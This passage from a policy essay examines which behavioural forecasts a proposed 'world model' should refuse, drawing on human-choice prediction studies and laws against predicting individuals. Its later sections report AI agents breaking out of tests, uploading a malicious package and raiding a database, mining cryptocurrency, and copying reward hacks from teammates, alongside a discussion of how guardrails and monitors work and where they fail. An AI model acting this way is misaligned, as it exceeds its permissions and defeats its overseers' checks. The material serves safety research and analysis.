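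| Question | Action test | Choice test |
|---|---|---|
| How much tax does a household with a stated income owe under current law? | allowed | allowed |
| How large will the national debt be, given stated deficits? | allowed | allowed |
| How much did household spending rise after the 2008 stimulus payments? | allowed | allowed |
| What will wheat cost in June? | allowed | refused |
| How much petrol will be sold next year? | allowed | refused |
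| How much less petrol will drivers buy if the tax on it rises? | refused | refused |
| Will the central bank raise interest rates? | refused | refused |

Rewording could again get round the action test, for example by asking how much less petrol will be sold after the tax rise.

Under the choice test, users could get only arithmetic, physical facts, economic history and conditional answers. For example, a finance ministry could ask what happens if it raises the tax rate on $1,000 billion of income from 20 to 25 per cent. If nobody changes their behaviour, revenue rises by $50 billion. If reported income falls by 4 per cent, revenue is 0.25 × $960 billion = $240 billion, a rise of only $40 billion. Like the health ministry, the finance ministry would have to supply the figure for people's reaction, here 4 per cent.

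CBO's practice suggests a narrower rule that would rule out far fewer forecasts. A world model could refuse to predict what a few named decision-makers, such as a legislature or a central bank, will do, and accept their decisions as stated assumptions. It would still forecast how millions of households and firms respond. The finance ministry would get its 4 per cent figure, and a company planning for next year would get a forecast for each tax law that might pass, but not the chance of each one passing.

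## Models trained to predict human choices

Some AI systems answer only agent questions. Centaur, for example, takes a description of a psychology experiment and a participant's choices so far, and gives probabilities for the next choice. Other systems simulate how a particular person would fill in a survey, or how a thousand Americans would react to a message. The agent rule would bar the public from using any of these systems. Researchers have tested them on both individuals and groups, and the results differ enough to suggest a less restrictive rule, which would refuse only predictions about identifiable people.

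### How Centaur learned from experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model anyone can download, and rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and the text records each key they press and the points they win. In others, they pick lotteries, memorise letters or guess the weather from tarot cards.

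During training, the model read these transcripts and predicted which key the participant would press next. The team scored only those predictions, so the model learned to imitate the participants rather than the instructions. The team kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues scored each model by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44 on new participants. Since e^−0.44 is 0.64, it typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did. The table converts all the main scores the same way.

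| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

To test Centaur on new participants, the team held back data from a tenth of the people in each experiment. In all but one experiment, Centaur beat the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task the same. The training data included choices between two slot machines and among more than three, but never exactly three, and no experiments on logic.

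In these tests Centaur could see what each participant had already done. A harder test is to have it play a whole experiment itself, seeing only its own earlier choices. In one slot-machine task played this way, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent.

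### A good fit without a theory

Psychologists have mostly objected to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it leads towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They reason that a theory should rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn that pattern if the data contained it. They also point out that nobody has given human participants the plain-text versions that Centaur reads, so the human and model results don't come from quite the same test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a model tuned on a dataset may succeed because of features of that dataset.

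This matters less for the agent rule than for psychology. A fraudster who can predict which pensioners will pay does not need to know why. But a model that has only learned patterns may fail when circumstances change, which would make it less useful and less dangerous. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found such failures in models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task. Under new experimental conditions, the predictions could be wildly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship. The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Their models were regressions built on a language model's numerical summaries of the text, so the result does not negate Centaur's success with three slot machines. Still, governments usually want predictions about untried policies, where Lucas expected models of past behaviour to fail.

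### Simulating a particular person

Centaur's data on its participants consist only of their choices in an experiment. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 actual Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered a long social survey and a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

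For each person, the team gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. In the first version of the work, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The work became known for this figure, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats it. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports how often each method picked the right answer.

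| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or 75 per cent, on that scale. A fairer measure starts from there. The best simulation covers

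(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

of the distance between treating everyone alike and matching people as well as they match themselves. That is still a lot to learn about a stranger, and basic demographic facts provide almost none of it.

The simulations did much worse in the games, where people decided how much money to share with or entrust to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players pursued their own earnings more than the real ones did, even when the simulations were given a two-hour life story. So the method predicts what people say about themselves better than what they do with their money. After collecting the data, three members of the team co-founded Simile, which sells this kind of simulation.

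*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less favourable results. It compared simulated people with the real people they were based on and found an average correlation of only 0.20. Park and colleagues reproduced several of the problems it reported when they gave the model only demographic facts. Those simulations agreed with a simulation of a generic person 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent of the time. When the model had the interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 per cent and agreement with the actual person rose to 73 per cent.

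Even a correlation of 0.20 could be useful to a criminal. Suppose a fraudster has a list of 10,000 pensioners, 2 per cent of whom would pay a fake invoice. If he writes to 1,000 of them at random, about 20 will pay. Now suppose he can score each pensioner, and the scores have a correlation of 0.20 with how easily people fall for such letters. If the scores and this susceptibility both follow a bell curve, and he writes to the 1,000 pensioners with the highest scores, about 42 will pay. That is roughly twice as many, even though he still can't tell whether a given pensioner will pay.

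The information can also come from written text. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used short essays that children had written at age 11 about their hopes for the future. The essays predicted the children's later ability and education about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data did. Together, the three sources explained 38 per cent of the variation in how far the children eventually got in education.

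### Predicting experiments and surveys

Most proposed uses need only the average response of a group, which is easier to predict. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Typically, one group reads a message, another does not, and both answer the same questions. The team had GPT-4 play members of each group and took the difference between the groups' answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were as accurate as human forecasters' predictions or more so.

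*Nature* published an expanded version in 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, explains in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who used these predictions to plan a study would recruit a quarter of the people required. The simulations by Park and colleagues exaggerated effects even more, by a factor of 4.9 in the median experiment, so a study planned with them would have about a twenty-fourth of the participants it needed.

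Other tests gave broadly similar results. According to *The AI interviewer*, a team led by Cui repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Chen and colleagues predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which brought its predictions for unseen studies 36 per cent closer to the real spread of answers.

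Results for surveys are more mixed. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work for a polling company, which has a reason to doubt that AI can replace polls. But the pattern is plausible, because language models are trained on many reports of presidential polls. Pew Research Center, which also conducts polls, concludes from its own and others' studies that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

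Simulating survey respondents is attractive because it costs less than surveying people. QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) puts the cost of a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people at tens of thousands of dollars. A health ministry could use simulations to try out fifty vaccination messages and then test the best three on real people. *Conditional Endorsement* simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and it describes other teams' simulations of a universal basic income and of vaccine hesitancy. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* recommends a more cautious use, in which predictions supplement answers from real participants.

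The agent rule would forbid all of these uses. Conditional answers would help very little, because the health ministry wants to know about the behaviour itself. The ministry could still ask how people responded to similar messages in past trials, but it would have to judge for itself how far those results apply to the new message.

### Choosing the message that works

A propagandist could use the same predictions. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against Covid. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such posts and still help a user pick the most damaging ones from an existing set. The request can also look legitimate, because a ministry deciding which rumours to rebut first would ask for the same ranking.

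Exaggerated effects are no obstacle here, because the propagandist needs only the order. Suppose that he has 20 messages, that they shift opinion by 2 percentage points on average, and that their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will typically shift opinion by 3.9 points. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the true effects, the message that he picks will shift it by

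2 + 0.85 × 1.87 = 3.6 points

on average, where 1.87 is how many standard deviations the best of 20 typically lies above the mean. That is probably too generous to the model. The correlation of 0.85 covers experiments on many subjects, while the propagandist has to compare similar messages about one. The *Nature* study found lower correlations in very large experiments that test many treatments side by side. At 0.4 he would get 2.7 points, which is still a third more than he would get by choosing at random.

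The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this sort of selection changes opinions more than knowing about the individual does. In a study that *Science* published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. In some conversations, the model received personal information about the person, which added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. In others, a second model predicted how persuasive several possible replies would be, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. This added about 2.3 points on average for models with openly available weights, and less for the strongest commercial models.

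A smaller study found a larger effect from personalisation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and a few similar facts, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates with a human. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. But the plausible range for the increase was wide, from 26 to 161 per cent, and Hackenburg's team had many times more participants. On present evidence, predicting which reply will work adds more to persuasion than tailoring the reply to the person. This fits the simulations, since Park's team learned little about individuals from demographic facts, and GPT-4 recovered fewer than half of the interactions in Cui's experiments.

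Persuasion experiments do not cover every misuse, though. A stalker who wants to know when his former partner will be at home, or a blackmailer who wants to know whether a victim will go to the police, needs to predict what one particular person will do, and an average across many people is not enough for that.

### Two laws against narrower predictions

A French law of March 2019 forbids reusing the names and other identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure or let litigants look for a favourable court.

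The ban applies if prediction is either the purpose of the reuse or its effect, so it is harder to evade than a rule about how questions are worded. A lawyer may ask how often a certain kind of appeal succeeds in a given court, but if one judge hears all such appeals, the answer describes that judge. A world model's interface would face the same problem, and it could detect such cases only with information about how the court assigns appeals to judges.

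The French ban also makes judges harder to hold accountable, because it contains no exemption for researchers or journalists. Before it passed, the lawyer and programmer Michaël Benesty had published figures suggesting that French judges differed widely in how often they rejected migrants' appeals. Publishing such a comparison with the judges' names would now be a crime, although the public should arguably know about such differences.

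Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act is narrower in a different way. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts systems that help a human assess whether somebody was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also allows predictions that don't profile individuals, such as where customs officers are likely to find drugs on known smuggling routes.

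The scope of the European ban depends heavily on the word "solely". A system that predicts burglary from a man's age, address and temperament is illegal, but the case is less clear if it also uses his record of past offences. Neither ban appears to have led to a prominent prosecution or fine, so there is little evidence of how courts would treat borderline cases. Both bans, however, allow most predictions about people. The French law protects a small group whose independence matters to everyone, and the European one targets a use in which a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty.

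### A rule about identifiable people

A world model could follow a broader version of these laws by refusing to predict the behaviour of any identifiable person, while still answering questions about groups, organisations and people in general. The table compares this with the agent rule.

| Question | Agent rule | Rule about identifiable people |
|---|---|---|
| How many workers would stay in a pension scheme that enrolled them automatically? | refused | allowed |
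| Which of these 20 messages would persuade most people to get vaccinated? | refused | allowed |
| Which of these 20 posts would put most people off vaccination? | refused | allowed |
| Would this voter stay at home after reading this message? | refused | refused |
| Which pensioners on this list would pay a fake invoice? | refused | refused |
| Will this patient take her tablets? | refused | refused |
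| What would an expert chemist do to make LSD? | refused | allowed |

This rule would keep most of the benefit. Pilot studies, surveys, health campaigns and policy tests concern groups and need little information about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. The ministries in earlier sections could also get their figures for how people react to deaths or taxes. Under this rule, the model would refuse only two of the twelve forecasting questions sorted earlier, about a chess player's rating and Sam Altman's job, compared with six under the action test.

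Refusing questions about individuals would hurt people with good reasons to ask them. A nurse may want to know which patients will stop taking their tablets in order to offer them help, and a farmer below a dam needs to know what its operator will do. Diplomats would get no forecasts about a foreign president. An exemption for public officials acting in their official roles would restore some of these answers, but it would also remove the protection that France gives its judges.

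Enforcing the rule would take more than a search for names. Park and colleagues needed only their participants' interview transcripts, not their names. A user could paste in a neighbour's emails, call the author "a woman in her fifties" and ask what she would do. The interface might instead limit how much a user may provide about any one person. Basic demographic facts would be fairly safe to allow, since they raised accuracy by only about one point over giving everyone the same answer. But the limit would have to be strict, because the simulations still got 67.1 per cent of the survey answers right when the team randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words. The shortened interviews kept about three-quarters of the full interviews' improvement over demographic facts.

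A limit on detail also works only when users have to supply the detail. A world model trained on the internet may already have a great deal of information about a politician or a prolific blogger, so a short description could be enough for it to use all of that information in its prediction. Adding random noise to answers (covered in a later section on statistical databases) could hide an individual's contribution to a group figure, but it would not help when the question is about one person.

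The chemist in the last row of the table is a more basic problem for a rule about identifiable people. LawZero's own example of a question to refuse is about an unspecified expert. The answer is dangerous because any skilled person with that goal would do much the same thing, so hiding the person's identity protects no one. The rule would stop a fraudster from sorting his list of pensioners, but it would leave recipes and mass persuasion entirely to the harm threshold.

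## Predicting what AI agents will do

The agent rule covers AI systems as well as people, so the public could not ask a world model whether an AI agent will cheat, break into a computer or ignore an instruction. Safety researchers ask such questions constantly, and LawZero's planned guardrail for AI agents would have to ask many of them too. (A later section covers the related claim that a model with no knowledge of people could not help with alignment.)

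### What a guardrail has to ask

Lu and Bengio give the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. The surrounding software compares these estimates with preset limits. It then lets the agent proceed, sends the action to a person for approval, or switches to something safer.

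Most of this is about code, but a new weakness does harm mainly if an attacker finds and uses it. In general, if an action a can provoke various reactions r from people or AI systems, the chance of harm H is

Q(H | do(a)) = Σ Q(r | do(a)) × Q(H | do(a), r),

where the sum runs over the possible reactions. Q(r | do(a)), the chance of a reaction, answers an agent question. Q(H | do(a), r), the chance of harm if that reaction occurs, answers an outcome question. A guardrail that obeyed the agent rule would know how bad each reaction would be, but not how likely.

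A guardrail can sometimes recognise harm without predicting anyone's behaviour. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places in the booking system, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The cancellation was itself the harm, so a guardrail could have recognised it without such a prediction.

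### A break-in that began with an upload

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It expected its fictional target to install the package. Instead, fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to get into its owner's live database.

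Uploading a package only copies a file to a server. The harm depends on who installs the package and what the model does with any data the package collects, so a guardrail estimating the harm would have had to predict the behavior of both the security companies and Mythos 5. A cautious guardrail could instead have predicted only what the package would do on a computer that installed it. The package would harvest login details, which is reason enough to block the upload.

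Mythos 5's behaviour would have been difficult to predict. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from saved points in the incident, edited the evidence it saw, and counted how often it went ahead. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real just before it committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

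The model's own account of its situation was also unreliable. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. LawZero's contextualisation should help, because the Predictor would treat "this is a simulation" as a record of what the agent wrote.

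A single run can mislead a forecaster too. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real, but in most of the researchers' reruns it continued the attack.

Averages over many runs can mislead even more. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when the researchers rebuilt a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. The average was low because the situation rarely arose. Anthropic's tests before release missed the behaviour because they did not include a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

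LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* warns that hidden drives in language models might lead to behaviour we cannot predict. One of its examples is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection out of the firm's network and used the firm's processors to mine cryptocurrency. If nobody can predict such behaviour, LawZero's guardrail can't either. But a guardrail has an easier task than a forecaster, because it checks each action before it happens. It would only have to detect the danger when the agent asked to open the connection, even if nobody had foreseen that the agent might start mining.

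### Cheating that spreads

When AI agents work in teams, a guardrail also has to account for how other agents will react. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

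Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time in the first experiment. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the instructions lacked that sentence and the record was still empty. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work.

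Suppose that an agent in a team of four asks to add such a cheat to the record. The direct effect is a few more lines in a file. But if the other three agents read it and behave as Vaid's did, the expected number of extra cheats is

3 × (0.94 − 0.04) = 2.7.

A guardrail that could not predict what the teammates would do would miss most of the harm. Rejecting a cheat also does not necessarily make it harmless. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was nearly always labelled as rejected.

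Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents received a new problem in the same conversation. Of those who had already seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. A predictor would therefore need to know in some detail how a team is organised.

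Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio quote one agent's reasoning from the lead-up: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue."

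### Cheating rates and small samples

Buyers of AI agents might look up how often each model cheats instead of making such detailed predictions. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

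| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to help a company choose a model, but a guardrail can't use them to predict whether the next action will be a cheat. A model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time on average might do so at that rate in every scenario, or 20 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

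Other tests suggest that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its situation. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, but it never cheated in the 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. If its true rate in Vaid's experiment had been 4.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no cheating would have been about 3 per cent.

Even the ranking of two models by how often they cheat can change between settings. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, a difference that could be chance. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates'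 code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Small samples make rare behaviour harder still to forecast. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, the highest rate of bad behaviour that is still consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. Five clean runs of one Gray Swan variant would leave room for a cheating rate of 45 per cent on that variant. The 84 clean cases in Vaid's experiment leave room for 3.5 per cent. An evaluator who wanted to show that the rate was below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean runs.

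Evaluators can sometimes learn more from a small sample by estimating the chance of bad behaviour in each situation, even when it never occurs. A developer can calculate the chance of a particular bad reply from a language model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose the highest chance is one in 100,000 among 100 situations and one in 10,000 among 1,000. If it keeps rising tenfold whenever the number of situations does, it will reach one in 100 among 100,000. The developer could then expect bad replies after release even if none appeared in testing.

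This kind of extrapolation assumes that the new situations resemble those already tested. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objects more broadly that such evaluations can prove a problem exists, but a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test, or about software that calls the model repeatedly in complicated ways. Anthropic's incidents illustrate this, because more runs of its existing tests would never have included the misconfigured exercise.

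### Bounding the harm without a prediction

A guardrail could instead check every possible reaction and block an action if any of them would make harm too likely. It would replace the sum in the earlier formula with the largest value of Q(H | do(a), r). Calculating this worst case requires only outcome questions, so the agent rule would permit it.

Suppose that a manufacturer's AI agent wants to cancel an order, and that the harm to avoid is a factory shutdown. If the supplier accepts the cancellation, the chance of a shutdown is 0 per cent. If the supplier retaliates by stopping its other deliveries, the chance is 60 per cent. With a simple limit of 5 per cent, used here in place of LawZero's log-odds threshold, a worst-case guardrail blocks the cancellation. But if a world model predicts a 3 per cent chance of retaliation, the chance of a shutdown is

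0.03 × 60% = 1.8%,

and the cancellation goes ahead.

The prediction can be rough, because any chance of retaliation below 5 ÷ 60, or about 8.3 per cent, leads to the same decision. Past records might even be enough for the manufacturer, and the agent rule allows questions about them. If 35 suppliers had accepted similar cancellations and none had retaliated, the formula for clean runs would put the rate below 8.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Somebody would still have to judge whether this supplier was like the others.

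The agent could also change its plan by first buying enough spare parts that, even if the supplier retaliated, the chance of a shutdown would be only 4 per cent. The cancellation would then pass without any prediction about the supplier. But the spare parts cost money and would be wasted if the supplier was never going to retaliate.

Worst-case reasoning becomes impractical when almost anything could happen. The recipient of a routine email might respond by resigning or suing the company, so a guardrail that accounted for every possible response would block most emails. It has to ignore far-fetched reactions, but deciding which ones are far-fetched means roughly predicting how people will behave. Climate modellers face the same problem when they decide which emissions paths are plausible enough to include.

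### How ARIA's programme treats people

Dalrymple's paper describes the most ambitious plan for this kind of bound, Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. Experts and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI agent works, such as an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then try to prove that the chance of serious harm stays below a limit, and a simpler program would check the proof. In the paper's example, the limit applies to the chance that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

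The plan does not ban modelling human behaviour. Its possible applications include epidemics, consumer demand and robots that work around people, and in one example a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Dalrymple wants the models to combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, in which a quantity is unknown and nobody has a probability for it. One proposed method searches for the worst value each such unknown could take. A modeller could therefore use probabilities for household electricity demand, which companies have measured for years, and assume that a saboteur would take the most harmful action available.

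The programme avoids much of the difficulty because Dalrymple looks for applications in areas that scientists already understand in broad terms and that are "predictable in principle". Dalrymple also warns that models of crime or social outcomes can contain biases that are hard to notice. The updated plan relies less on strict bounds than the original. It allows probability estimates that become more accurate with more computation, but doesn't guarantee their accuracy for any given amount of computation.

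Anthropic's incidents support worst-case measures in one respect. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting them off would have worked whatever the models tried to do, so it required no forecast of their behaviour. But everyone involved thought the machines were already cut off. A proof that assumed this would have been wrong about the real machines, even if it was correct about the mathematical model of them. Dalrymple's plan partly addresses this problem by checking, while a system runs, whether incoming data still match the mathematical model.

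Bounds are therefore most useful where engineers can limit what an agent can do and confirm that the limit is in place. Predictions are harder to avoid when the agent's job is to deal with suppliers, customers or other AI agents. If an office assistant's guardrail never predicted how anyone would behave, it would probably block so much that the assistant's owner would switch it off.

### Separate access for overseers

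LawZero could keep the agent rule for the public and let overseers ask agent questions, but it would have to decide who counts as an overseer. AISI would easily qualify, and so would METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. This shows that a company can open itself to outside inspection, although Anthropic still had to agree.

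Companies that buy the guardrail are a harder case. Anyone who runs an AI agent has a reason to buy the guardrail, including a political campaign whose agent writes to voters. If every buyer qualified as an overseer, the restriction on the public would have little effect. LawZero could give buyers only the guardrail's decisions and reserve the underlying probabilities for a few institutions.

The guardrail's decisions can reveal roughly how an agent is likely to behave, even when users aren't allowed to ask. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a shutdown. It allows the cancellation when retaliation by the supplier would carry a 60 per cent chance of a shutdown, but blocks it when the manufacturer describes a factory where that chance is 80 per cent. The manufacturer can then work out that the predicted chance of retaliation is between 6.25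 and 8.3 per cent.

Overseers' accounts could also be misused. An employee could sell access or use it to act on a personal grudge, and a thief could steal a password. Security firms are vulnerable too, since the login details that the model used in the Mythos 5 incident came from one. LawZero could reduce the damage by limiting each overseer to questions about the systems it oversees. For example, METR needs predictions about what Claude will do, but not about voters.

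Researchers can publish their results without revealing much. Gray Swan publishes its cheating rates but keeps the test questions private so that developers don't train new models on them. The rates might help a criminal find a model that readily breaks rules, but customers need the same rates to avoid such a model.

Choosing who should decide on access is also difficult. For the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple proposed a diverse board that would govern what the organisation publishes and who may use its systems. The board's only mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceed the risks. A similar board for a world model would be better than leaving the choice to sales staff, but it would still have to decide which critics of the AI industry could use one of the best tools for studying that industry.

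The agent rule would not stop outside researchers from studying AI agents. Vaid, who had no co-authors on the study of cheating, works at Harvard Business School and experimented on models that were already available. But an unrestricted world model could have helped to choose the most promising experiments before anyone paid to run thousands of agents. The rule would hinder research more on systems that outsiders can't run, such as Anthropic's internal research model or a future network of millions of agents.

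Losing outsiders' predictions could also make developers' mistakes harder to find. In its first search, Anthropic missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Its staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

A looser rule would let the public ask agent questions about AI systems but not about people. The concern about manipulating voters and pensioners would not apply to a question about how often Claude cheats. But the chemist problem would return, because the answer to "What would Mythos 5 do to get into this company's database?" could give an attacker a plan. LawZero could allow questions about whether an AI system will break a rule and refuse questions about how. A patient user could still rebuild the plan one answer at a time, by asking whether the system's next step would be to register an email account, then whether it would be to upload a package.

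## Finding a chess move without asking about a player

A user may be able to get an expert's plan without asking what any expert would do. Chess is a harmless test case, and it came up in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and his team proposed Scientist AI. LawZero's researchers hold that a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that learns only to be accurate has none. A critic objected that anyone could train a system to classify chess moves by quality. Once a user plays the moves it rates highest, the classifier is a chess player, although the only change is that its outputs are now called moves instead of ratings.

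Another participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. A truthful system's answers don't depend on what anyone will do with them. Suppose a father is teaching his daughter chess and wants to lose, so he plays the move with the lowest score. The classifier gives him the same scores it would if he wanted to win, and he loses. A system that selected its scores to cause a win would have a reason to falsely give the best move the lowest score, so that he would play it.

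The reply is convincing about the classifier, which has no aims however people use its scores. But the agent rule exists to prevent misuse, and the critic's objection has merit there, because someone who follows the scores gets a strong player's moves without asking about a player.

### Thirty questions a move

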